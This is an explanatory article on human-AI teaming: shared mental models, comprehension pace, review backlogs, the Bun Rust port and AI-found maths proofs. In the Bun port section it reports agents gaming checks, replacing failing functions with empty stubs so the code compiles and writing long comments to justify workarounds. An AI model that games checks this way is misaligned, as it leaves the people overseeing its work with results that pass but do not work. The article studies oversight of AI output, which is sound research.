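# Human-AI teaming: shared mental models and keeping pace with AI-proposed solutions

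## The basic ideas of joint problem-solving, mental models and pace

Human-AI teaming is joint work in which one or more people and one or more AI systems must coordinate to complete a task. This definition closely follows the one in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review that concentrates on military operations. The subject draws on older research on human crews and operators of automated machinery, and now also includes programmers who use coding assistants and mathematicians who read machine-written proofs.

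A recurring practical difficulty is that an AI system can propose finished work faster than a person can understand it. The person then ends up approving, rejecting or building on something they do not understand, yet usually remains answerable for the result. The National Academies committee found general agreement in the literature that a human should be in charge of a human-AI team.

Some researchers object to the word "team". The committee discusses the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues that calling AI a teammate may mislead users and prefers words like "supertool", which make clear that the person is in control. The committee kept "team" because the members depend on each other's work, but said the word does not make person and machine equal in authority or responsibility. The choice of word does not affect the problem of keeping pace with the AI.

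### Moving a library

Suppose a librarian, Ruth, has ten days to move a town library into a new building. She has two vans, a dozen volunteers and a lift that holds one trolley. She describes the job to an AI system and asks for a schedule that disrupts readers as little as possible. Two minutes later, the system gives her a schedule that moves the reference books first and the children's room last, with the vans alternating. The schedule is a *proposal*, which here means any solution, plan, piece of code, proof or recommendation that an AI puts forward for a person to judge or use. Ruth's *comprehension time*, the time she needs to understand the schedule well enough to judge it, is about ten minutes.

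Ruth judges it against what she already knows: Saturday is the busiest day, the atlas cases do not fit in the smaller van, and volunteers slow down after lunch. This knowledge is her *mental model* of the move. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, describes mental models as long-term knowledge structures that people use to describe, explain and predict the world. They are simplified and have large gaps because a complete picture would take too much effort to use. Ruth can also use hers to work out in her head what would happen if a van broke down on day two.

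A *shared mental model* exists when team members hold compatible models of the task (taskwork) and of each other's roles and abilities (teamwork). Ruth's taskwork model includes the lift, and her teamwork model includes the fact that the system has no information about the atlas cases unless she types it in. When the models match, each member can anticipate what the other will need, so researchers expect shared models to improve performance. They usually measure the match by comparing members' answers to the same questions. Matching models can still be wrong, for example when a librarian mistakenly believes that the lift takes two trolleys and the schedule is based on the same error.

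We can mostly leave open whether software can have a mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes one line of work that defines sharing in terms of mutually compatible expectations. Under that definition, we need only ask whether Ruth and the system would give the same answers about the move and about each other's part in it.

*Situation awareness* is shorter-lived than a mental model. Mica Endsley, who developed the concept, divides it into three levels, each building on the one before. On day three Ruth notices that a van has not come back (perception). She realises that the fiction shelves will stand empty until noon (comprehension). She foresees that the one o'clock volunteers will have nothing to unload (projection). Her mental model stays in long-term memory, while her situation awareness comes from applying that model to what she sees now. Endsley (1995),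 in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, names attention and working memory as critical limits on forming situation awareness. Ruth has little of either to spare when she has to read a new schedule and look out for a van.

*Common ground* is the knowledge that collaborators know they share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One partner presents something, and the contribution is complete only when the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Nobody reaches perfect understanding, so people settle for enough to serve their current purpose, and how much evidence they want depends on that purpose. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of a man who hates being stood up in public and therefore needs strong evidence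 that his friend has understood the arrangement.

Ruth and the system have common ground about which library is moving and when, but not about what "as little disruption as possible" means. The schedule keeps the number of closed days low, whereas Ruth meant that no school class should lose its weekly visit. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) call this conceptual misalignment in *Alignment Games*. Their example is a request to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old, which one collaborator takes to mean cartoons and bright colours and another bold shapes and less text. Both readings fit the words, so neither partner has any reason to ask which is meant.

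Roschelle and Teasley (1995), in *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*, extend the idea of common ground to people who are working on a problem. They define collaboration as a continued attempt to construct and maintain a shared conception of a problem, and distinguish it from cooperation, in which partners divide the work and each does a portion. They call this shared conception the *joint problem space*. It contains the goals, a description of the current state, the available actions and the associations that connect these. For the library, a goal is to keep the school visits, the state includes atlas cases in the basement, and an action is to hire a bigger van for a day. The association is that the bigger van helps only if the cases leave before the next class arrives. A finished schedule contains many actions but very few of these associations. To maintain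 the joint problem space, partners have to introduce knowledge and get it accepted, watch for signs that they understand things differently, and resolve those differences when they get in the way.

### How the person falls behind

People do this to each other too. Roschelle and Teasley transcribed two fifteen-year-olds, Gary and Sam, working at a computer simulation with one mouse. The boys had to set two arrows, for velocity and acceleration, so that a particle copied the flight of a ball tossed straight up. They agreed on the directions of the arrows. Then Sam, who had the mouse, tried one length after another, while Gary looked for a principle that would separate the effects of the two arrows. Sam reported his moves aloud but did not answer Gary's remarks, and Gary eventually stopped responding and played with the microphone. Sam was acting while Gary was still working out what the problem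 was. They recovered when Gary asked whether the ball was going up too slowly or too fast and Sam answered him. A poor partnership does not explain the breakdown, because this pair was among the most collaborative that Roschelle and Teasley had studied.

With an AI the same thing happens on a larger scale. While Ruth is still deciding what she means by disruption, the system may already have generated and dropped a dozen schedules, including one that moved the children's room first and jammed the lift on Saturday. Subramonyam and colleagues describe this kind of asymmetry in an appendix. Two collaborators can have the same information but differ in how long and how deeply each has reasoned about it. Someone short of time or expertise tends to work from a partial, rule-of-thumb model, so the two can become misaligned even when their beliefs don't differ. The passage is brief and theoretical,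 and it draws mostly on research about human thinking, so applying it to software that searches through plans is an inference. But it does explain why giving Ruth access to all of the system's inputs would not be enough for her to catch up with it.

Ruth receives the schedule without the alternatives. Some loss of this kind is normal, because speakers say less than they have in mind and listeners fill the gaps from common ground, but it matters here. If the system dropped the children's-room-first plan because the lift holds only one trolley, and the new building's manager has since offered a second lift, only Ruth could reopen the question, and nothing on her screen prompts her to.

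So she judges the schedule by what she can see. The columns are tidy, there are no obvious clashes and every room is accounted for. Subramonyam and colleagues point to research in which people felt more certain about material that was easy to process, even when they had understood little of it. Ruth approves the schedule. If it is wrong, she has shown *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI's proposal when it is wrong.

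The system then builds a volunteer rota on the approved schedule. Clark and Brennan observe that a murmured "uh huh" in conversation signals that the listener is passing up the chance to ask for a repair. A click on "approve" signals about the same thing, and it is weaker evidence of understanding than a reply that only someone who had followed could give. They also note that a failure to understand one utterance is likely to undermine the next. By the time the van bookings and the notice to the schools have followed the rota, Ruth is supervising a plan she could not rebuild if the system went down. Human-factors researchers, who documented this pattern among pilots and plant operators, call it the *out-of-the-loop problem*, in which a supervisor of automation loses awareness and skill and becomes slow or unable to take over.

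Part of the cause is how the effort of communicating is divided. Clark and Brennan distinguish the speaker's effort in formulating a message from the listener's effort in understanding it, and they argue that people in conversation try to keep the combined effort low. A human colleague finds it tiring to write thirty schedules, so she has her own reasons to stop and check. An AI system can write them with almost no effort, which leaves nearly all of the work to the reader.

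### Thirty proposals an hour

Suppose the system produces a proposal every 2 minutes, starting at minute 0, and Ruth still needs 10 minutes to understand each one. In an hour she receives 60 ÷ 2 = 30 proposals and understands 60 ÷ 10 = 6, or one in five. If the system stopped then, she would need another four hours to read the remaining 24. She finishes the sixth proposal at minute 60, but it arrived at minute 10, so the newest proposal she understands is already 50 minutes old. If the system were twice as fast, she would receive 60 proposals in the hour and still understand six.

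These figures assume that she reads without a break and does nothing else, which makes them too high. They also assume that her comprehension time is constant, which pushes them too low, because that time falls as she learns how the system builds its schedules. This reduction is the most direct help that a shared mental model can give. If her comprehension time fell to five minutes, she would understand 12 of the 30.

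Not every proposal needs ten minutes. A change to the tea rota is easy to undo, so a glance is enough. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* makes a related point about specialists: in a fairly complex system, it is unreasonable to expect any one member to have an accurate model of the whole task. The number of unread proposals is therefore a concern only to the extent that the person has to answer for them, change them later or take over when they fail. An "approve" button gives Ruth only two of the five conditions for meaningful control listed by a NATO working group that the National Academies cite: freedom to choose and the power to affect the system. It does not give her time to engage with the system, enough understanding of the situation, or the ability to predict what the system will do.

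In the library move, each proposal builds on the one before, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. If Ruth reads in order, she understands only the first six proposals when the plan has reached number 30, so she does not understand the plan in force. If the proposals were independent, such as designs for thirty unrelated signs, understanding any six would let her make six sound decisions. But if the seventh proposal in the library plan contains a mistake, she finishes reading it at minute 70, when 28 later proposals already depend on it, and she must either undo them or accept the mistake.

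Errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose each proposal has an independent 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious flaw. Twenty-four unread proposals on unrelated matters would contain one or two bad ones (24 × 0.05 = 1.2), and each would affect only the matter it dealt with. If each proposal builds on the one before and nobody corrects anything, the chance that the last of the 24 rests on at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that people have to add to their common ground in an orderly way, checking each addition well enough for the purpose at hand, and a team that skips these checks lets flaws build up. Ruth could go straight to the newest version if it replaces everything earlier, but she would then have to absorb thirty rounds of decisions at once, and ten minutes would not be enough.

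### What the person can do about it

The easiest response is to skim. Ruth can get through all thirty proposals at two minutes each, but then she is back to judging tidy columns. She could instead carefully read six chosen at random. If exactly one of the thirty has a serious fault, she has a one-in-five chance of picking it. Sampling suits separate items of the same kind, but in a chain, a sampled proposal may make no sense without the ones before it.

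She could also delegate the checking to a volunteer, a program or a second AI. That can give her *verification*, which establishes that a proposal is correct, without *understanding*, which is knowing why it works and when it would fail. A program can confirm thirty times an hour that every shelf has a van and that no volunteer is in two places at once, but Ruth still won't know what to do when the lift stops on day four. The program also checks only the requirements it was given, so it misses the school visits, which nobody wrote down. If the requirements are complete and no one will need to change the result, verification may be all she needs.

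Another option is to slow the AI to one proposal every ten minutes, which is exactly how long Ruth needs to understand one. This gives up 24 proposals an hour, most of which she was not using. *Speed* is output per unit of time, while *pace* is how that output is spread over time, including the pauses. Six proposals an hour can arrive in a single burst at nine o'clock or at ten-minute intervals. The speed is the same, but after the burst Ruth spends most of the hour dividing her attention among several half-read schedules. A system can also keep a high speed and stop at the points that matter, for example before anyone pays for a van. At such a stop, called a *checkpoint*, the agent (an AI system that carries out steps by itself) waits until a person has judged its work or its next step. Some designers now propose deliberate pacing of this sort, and human partners already do something similar.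 Roschelle and Teasley note that collaborators withdraw from time to time to work on ideas too ill-formed to share, and that in successful collaborations a spell of intense exchange usually follows, which brings the idea into the joint problem space. Ruth has no chance to withdraw like this if the system fills every gap with another schedule.

The remaining option is to change what the system presents so that it takes less time to understand. Clark and Brennan describe how speakers often break difficult material into instalments and wait for a sign of understanding after each. For Ruth, the system might first show how it interpreted "disruption", then the two best schedules it dropped and why, then only the lines that have changed since the last version. Subramonyam and colleagues want interfaces to show the interpretation behind an output so that the user can correct it, which would have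 revealed the issue of the school visits before the system produced any schedule. *Co-planning* goes further by having the person and agent write and revise the plan together, both before and while it is carried out.

*Cognitive forcing* is a design that makes people think for themselves before they see or accept the AI's answer. Ruth might have to put the rooms in order on paper before the first schedule appears. The sketch could take her five minutes, half the time she needs to understand one schedule, and it is worth doing if it saves her at least five minutes in reading the schedules that follow.

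## Programming and data analysis with AI

The numbers in the library move example were invented, but programming and data analysis offer real measurements, because the tools log what the AI wrote and what the person did next. Code also has to keep working after its author has moved on, so someone will eventually need to understand it, even if nobody did when it was written.

### Thirty minutes with an unfamiliar dataset

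Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave the same problem and the same AI agent to 20 professionals at a large technology company (five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers). Participants had 30 minutes to prototype a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and hand in a notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanation). They thought aloud while they worked. The problem came from a take-home test for data scientists, who normally have several days to complete it without AI.

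The dataset did not record who had left, as the brief pointed out, so anyone who wanted a model first had to define a proxy for leaving and then judge how useful it was to predict that proxy. An agent that receives only the brief tends to define the proxy circularly. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and seldom meets their manager as a leaver, then train the model on working hours and meetings. The model would recover the rule the agent had just made up, reaching 90 per cent accuracy or more without learning anything about who leaves. Data scientists call this *label leakage*. It is easy to miss because the notebook looks finished and the score looks good.

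Some participants worked fast: they pasted the brief into the agent, let it choose the method and write the code, and skimmed its output. Others explored the data, broke the problem into steps, picked the method themselves and challenged the agent's results. On average, the nine people who began by pasting in the brief completed 82 per cent of the required notebook, and the five who began by exploring completed 18 per cent.

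Afterwards the researchers asked participants up to five questions about the work, such as what had been used as a proxy for leaving and which variables the model used. Two designers who had completed their notebooks got no points, while a data scientist who had completed an eighth of his got full marks. The seven participants with the best answers had completed an average of 30 per cent of the notebook, compared with 76 per cent for the eleven with weaker answers.

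Working slowly was feasible mainly for people who already knew the field. Only four participants both chose the method by hand and gave the agent substantive criticism in review, and all four rated as experts on a survey of data-science experience. One designer also tried to work slowly. He spent the session asking good questions, including how to handle right-censoring, where employees had not left by the time the data ended, but he built almost nothing and could not recall the specifics afterwards. To challenge the measure the agent substituted for employees leaving, a person has to know that the agent made a choice and what the alternatives were.

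Expertise did not guarantee understanding either, as three of the eight experts scored zero on the questions. One hands-off expert, who told the researchers "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," passed everything to three subagents and ran out of time before he could review their output.

Ma and colleagues attribute this to the growing amount that the person still has to understand and check as the agent extends the notebook. With a fixed deadline, the person may never catch up. This resembles Ruth's backlog, except that a novice could need longer than the whole session to understand the label problem. A slower agent would not have helped the designer much, because what he lacked takes days or weeks to learn.

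Participants were also poor judges of their own work and involvement. Those who had reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their finished notebooks, but the graders did not rate those notebooks any higher. Seven of the twelve novices had described themselves as more closely involved than they were in this task, although the survey asked about their usual work and the task was new to them.

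The study is small, and Ma and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. The scoring may also create part of the trade-off between finishing and understanding, because the researchers left out questions about stages a participant had not reached, and someone who had completed only an eighth of a notebook had less to explain. Some of the slow participants would probably have finished if they had been given several days. These limitations explain the data leakage less easily. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 produced one with leakage, and none of the 11 noticed, although four were experts.

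### Students who share the reasoning with an AI

Students who leave the reasoning to an AI can get better marks. *Unpacking Interaction Profiles and Strategies in Human-AI Collaborative Problem Solving* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 173 college students in Beijing, who each worked with four AI agents that had different personalities. After a lesson on artificial general intelligence, the students had 45 minutes to write about either how it could help niche academic disciplines or its risks and how to counter them. The agents wrote about 360 Chinese characters per turn, and the students wrote 49. The researchers categorised every turn and used a clustering program to group the students by what they did most.

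Seventy-eight students mainly asked the agents for reasons and explanations. Fifty-five mainly reasoned for themselves, extending what the agents had written or agreeing with it, and forty mainly asked the agents to expand on ideas. Students who asked for reasons got marks about half a standard deviation higher than those who reasoned for themselves, but the latter group reported more self-regulation, or setting goals and monitoring one's own thinking (4.12 against 3.84 on a questionnaire).

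The students chose how to work, so something other than the strategy may explain the marks, although the groups started with similar knowledge of the subject. The groups also overlap a good deal, scoring 0.22 on an index where 1 means perfect separation. Hao and colleagues label the high scorers' approach "delegated reasoning", but people also ask for explanations when they want to follow an argument. Nobody tested the students afterwards, so we cannot tell who learned from the explanations and who copied them.

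People working in groups may also approve an AI's proposals with little discussion, even though one member can question what another lets pass. Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, divided 179 undergraduates among 37 all-human teams of three and 37 teams of two people and a GPT-4 agent. Each team had 20 minutes in a text chat to rank 15 salvaged items by their value for survival after an emergency landing. The agent sent about as many messages as the people did, but its messages were nearly three times as long and often repeated earlier points. It suggested the strategy, set the priorities and kept prompting for agreement. In many teams, the people answered with short approvals.

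Once the students had worked out which teammate was the AI, they increasingly treated it as a secretary. They had it keep the list, and later also asked it whether an item mattered. Their language became more social than in the all-human teams, but the agent handled social exchanges badly. For example, when a student closed one session with "fire", slang for good work, the agent pointed out that fire cannot burn on the moon.

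Choi and colleagues compared the teams' language but did not report which teams ranked the items better. GPT-4 is several generations old. The exercise has a fixed correct answer, which the agent may have known, so some of the deference could have been sensible.

People can also take an idea from an AI without deferring to it. In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) had 45 computing students and recent graduates attempt two programming tasks alone and two with a coding agent. They passed 17 of 90 tasks alone (18.89 per cent) and 28 of 90 with the agent (31.11 per cent). Of the participants, 51 per cent said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, such as another core algorithm. Twelve of the 15 best performers said they had done so, and in the logs, the strongest participants worked through the approach with the AI.

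The agent passed only 0.67 per cent of the tasks without human help, but Luo and colleagues had deliberately kept tasks that leading models almost always failed. The models date from July 2025, and newer ones may solve many of these tasks alone. The study judged solutions by hidden tests, so it shows that the code worked but not how well the people who produced it could have explained it. Still, someone who agrees on an approach with the agent has a chance to understand the plan before there is much code to read.

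### A company that doubled its pull requests

In a company, one programmer usually writes a change to shared code and another reviews it. The author submits the change as a *pull request*, which the reviewer can comment on, approve or reject before anyone merges it. A faster author therefore creates a backlog for the reviewer.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer authored 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

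Some of that rise reflects company-wide trends. When He et al. compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a gain from AI of about 1.5 times. They are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Careful human review did not keep up with the growth in code. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share reviewed by automated AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed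 capacity for close reading, and most pull requests beyond it were approved without comment or checked automatically.

The usual measures of quality barely changed. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Reverts should have risen if lax review had let through much more broken code, so this is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

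Flat merge and revert rates can hide problems, though. A merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and review had become more lenient or automated. People revert a change only if they notice the fault and find reverting easier than patching, and reverting gets harder once other changes depend on the faulty one. The revert rate is also a poor measure of how much code works today but will be hard to maintain.

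Merge and revert rates don't measure how well reviewers understand the changes they approve. As long as the code runs, these rates can be the same whether every reviewer could rebuild those changes or none could.

Public code also contains many changes with no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular repositories. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may read a change without recording a review.

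The difference is smaller in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the median gap between these and pull requests with such signs was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how colleagues treat AI-written code. The review rate was much lower for heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agentic tools came into use, and later fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in repositories that stayed active throughout.

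Merging speed is a poor measure of how carefully anyone read the code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in public repositories merged faster on average than human ones, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge. One possible reason is that the agents in public repositories had smaller, better-defined tasks, whereas He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the change and compared work by the same author. Both studies found more comments on AI-written changes, though in the public data this held for four of the five agents, so reviewers who do engage with this code seem to find plenty to ask about.

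### Eight times the code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that the number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was roughly four times as much output.

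Kwa (2026), of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated what the eightfold figure implies for research as a whole, given that coding is only part of a researcher's job. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no human reviewer did.

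These figures count or estimate what people produced, but not how long the engineers spent directing agents and reading the results, or how much of the merged code anyone could explain.

He and colleagues report that experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent slower with AI in a trial METR ran in 2025. Ma and colleagues add that the developers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gain from AI grew over months of use and was small in older code, which might explain part of the slowdown in the trial.

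More recently, METR (2026) explored estimating time savings from transcripts of coding agent sessions. One AI model compresses each transcript, and another estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful results, excluding failed and abandoned work. The method compares only the output, so it doesn't measure how well people understand the code. Engineers usually understand code they write by hand, but they may not understand code they accept from an agent.

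### Porting Bun in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had AI agents rewrite Bun, a large program he had built in the Zig language, in Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its users kept running into memory faults, such as code that uses a piece of memory after releasing it, and Rust rules out many of these faults before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. Sumner writes as an insider. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

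Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a porting guide. Agents then documented how long each piece of data needs to stay in memory, and Sumner read the documents himself. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before applying it to the rest. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked only for reasons it would fail, and another applied their corrections. Sumner merged the result after 11 days.

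The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. To read them all in 11 eight-hour days, Sumner would have had to read about 101 lines a minute. If we assume a careful reviewer reads ten lines a minute, the job takes 892 hours, or 22 working weeks. At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so that reviewer would need more than two hours to read each minute's output.

Bun's existing test suite was the main substitute for reading the code. The suite was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against the Rust version. On Linux, it had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

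The Rust compiler provided a different kind of check by rejecting many memory faults outright, except in the roughly 4 per cent of the code in blocks marked "unsafe". The reviewing agents compared the new code with the old and with the guide. Sumner also read much of the code side by side and checked that these agents were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the lines by hand.

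The automatic checks needed watching. When Sumner told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stubs. Stubs compile, so his instruction, like Ruth's "as little disruption as possible", allowed a reading he had not meant. The agents also began writing suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

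The port introduced 19 known regressions (features that had worked and then broke), all of which the team has fixed. In one, an instruction that registers a file for live reloading sat inside a safety check. Zig runs the contents of such a check in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent drops the check and its contents from the version that users receive, so the code worked only in the developers' version. The two lines look almost the same, so a human reader could easily have missed the difference too. In another, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original used a larger number. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects hit.

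Sumner counts 128 old bugs that the new version fixes, compared with these 19 regressions. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This supports Sumner's statement that the tool now runs on the port.

Few projects start with these advantages. The old program defined the correct behaviour in almost every case, and the tests existed before the agents wrote any code. Sumner also knew the old code. He argues that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one, because the translation is mechanical. If he is right, his mental model of Bun still applied after the port, and he could judge the new code without learning its design from scratch.

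### Cognitive debt and intent debt

*Technical debt* is programmers' term for a shortcut that will create extra work later. Storey, a researcher cited by He and colleagues, extends the metaphor to weakened understanding and ownership of AI-written code, which she calls *cognitive debt* and *intent debt*. Cognitive debt is the understanding of a system that the people responsible for it have not developed and will need later. Intent debt arises when nobody has recorded what the code is for or why it works one way rather than another.

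Suppose a colleague inherits one of the complete notebooks from the attrition study. She can work out from the code how it defines a leaver, which reduces some of the cognitive debt but takes her an afternoon that the designer who handed in the notebook saved. She won't find out why the definition uses working hours and ignores, say, recent promotions, because the agent picked it and the designer never had a reason. She could ask an AI for one, but it would supply a justification after the fact.

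An expert in that study said he finds it hard to go back into an analysis that AI has built entirely, whereas if he had explored the data himself, he would know at once where to look. A person who skips several proposals may therefore need longer for each one that follows. Sumner's porting guide limited the intent debt because it recorded the rules that every file was supposed to follow.

Evidence that these debts build up is still limited. He et al. measured how much people reviewed, which is only a rough guide to what they understood. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no maintenance penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI help.

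### Whether people still need to read the code

Some of this evidence suggests that people no longer need to read all the code, because tests can establish that it works and AI reviewers can look for the remaining faults. The Bun port and the flat revert rate at the company that adopted AI review both support this view.

Human reading is also a weaker check than it seems. Ma and colleagues had participants review a flawed notebook without AI. Most caught faults that were plain from the text, and 70 per cent noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted the tool being studied. But nobody noticed that the notebook followed a correlation of practically zero (−0.005) with an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean. In the main task, two designers read most of the agent's output, and their notebooks scored 38 per cent for validity. One of them said she "cannot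 really pick out issues" but would keep reading.

However, AI reviewers in the same study missed label leakage, the fault that made a notebook worthless. One participant had agents criticise each other, and another asked the agent whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both submitted complete notebooks without discovering that their models leaked. Ma and colleagues also used an AI grader to draft marks, which human experts then checked. The experts agreed with about 91 per cent of the 160 marks and corrected the other 15, mostly on the validity of the model, where the AI had sometimes missed label leakage. They saw the AI's marks before giving their own, so its true error rate could be higher.

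The results differ largely because Bun had an independent standard of correctness, the original Zig code, against which an agent could check the Rust functions. The attrition model had no such standard. No existing program defines who counts as a leaver, and if an agent misreads the brief, the tests it writes from that brief are likely to repeat the mistake. Tests and AI review can therefore replace most line-by-line reading in a port, but much less of it in open-ended analysis.

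Code review passes knowledge between coworkers as well as finding defects, as He and colleagues note, but an AI reviewer can approve a change without any person learning what is in it. This matters for code that someone will have to repair at night, although that person needs to know only the design and the riskiest parts.

Ma et al. suggest having agents deliver work in smaller increments, with required check-ins. He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and track which code people no longer read. They do not specify how much a person must understand before code ships.

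## Mathematicians and proofs written by AI

Code that passes its tests is useful even if nobody has read it. Mathematicians usually want a proof to contain an idea that other people can use on the next problem, as well as to establish that a theorem is true. In May 2026 an AI system produced a proof that mathematicians understood and built on within a week. The proofs that followed in the autumn were much longer, and mathematicians have not absorbed them in the same way.

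### The unit distance counterexample

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs, because nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance and each pair uses two points. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes the unit. If the grid shrinks by a factor of five, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, because points 5 apart on the old grid are separated by 5 steps along one axis, or by 3 steps along one axis and 4 along the other. That gives about 6n pairs. Longer distances with more such combinations give more pairs, but the gain grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

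On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder reports that he puts the gain at roughly one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles (2^0.014 is about 1.01). Even a gain this small disproves the conjecture, which ruled out any lasting gain.

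OpenAI released the proof with a companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a complete argument in a few pages, followed by their individual comments. They explain that we can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to choose a richer number system and take more and more of its points. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's old bound again whichever system one chooses, so mathematicians had no reason to think that the choice mattered. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used a sequence of ever more complicated number systems. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample and thought of using systems of growing complexity, but the idea seemed "very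 scary" and such attempts often fail.

The nine also simplified the proof. The model's argument had to control how many different primes behave in each number system, and Sawin noticed after reading it that a single prime, such as 101, is enough. The simplified version gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive δ disproves the conjecture, so they could accept a smaller value to make the argument easier to follow. They also traced the proof's ideas to earlier papers, some of which the model had not properly cited.

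Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument was short. If it had been a bit longer, he writes, people might have been less willing to spend time on the details. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the list might begin with "look for a counterexample", followed by hints to generalise Erdős's grid and then to try number systems of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short. He proposed the measure to compare what people and AI can discover, but it is also a reasonable guide to how long a proof takes to understand, since an expert who has the hints can work out much of the rest.

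### Building on the proof within a week

On 21 May someone asked on MathOverflow, a question site for research mathematicians, what the best possible exponent was. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an answer from 23 May. Four days later, *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) used a related construction to settle a different problem.

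The sum-product conjecture was that adding and multiplying pairs of numbers from a large finite set cannot give both a number of different sums and a number of different products well below the maximum. Counting pairs of a number with itself, the whole numbers from 1 to 10 have 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of two have 19 products but 55 sums. Bloom and colleagues constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts are well below the maximum, again using number systems of ever higher degree. The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most.

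They write that the unit distance result inspired them to try this route. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, but the main ideas were their own, and the final proof needed much less number theory than the model's. This is better evidence of understanding than a referee's approval, because adapting a method to a new problem requires knowing which parts of it matter. But Bloom and Sawin were also two of the nine who wrote the companion paper, so the quick reuse is mostly evidence about people who were already well prepared.

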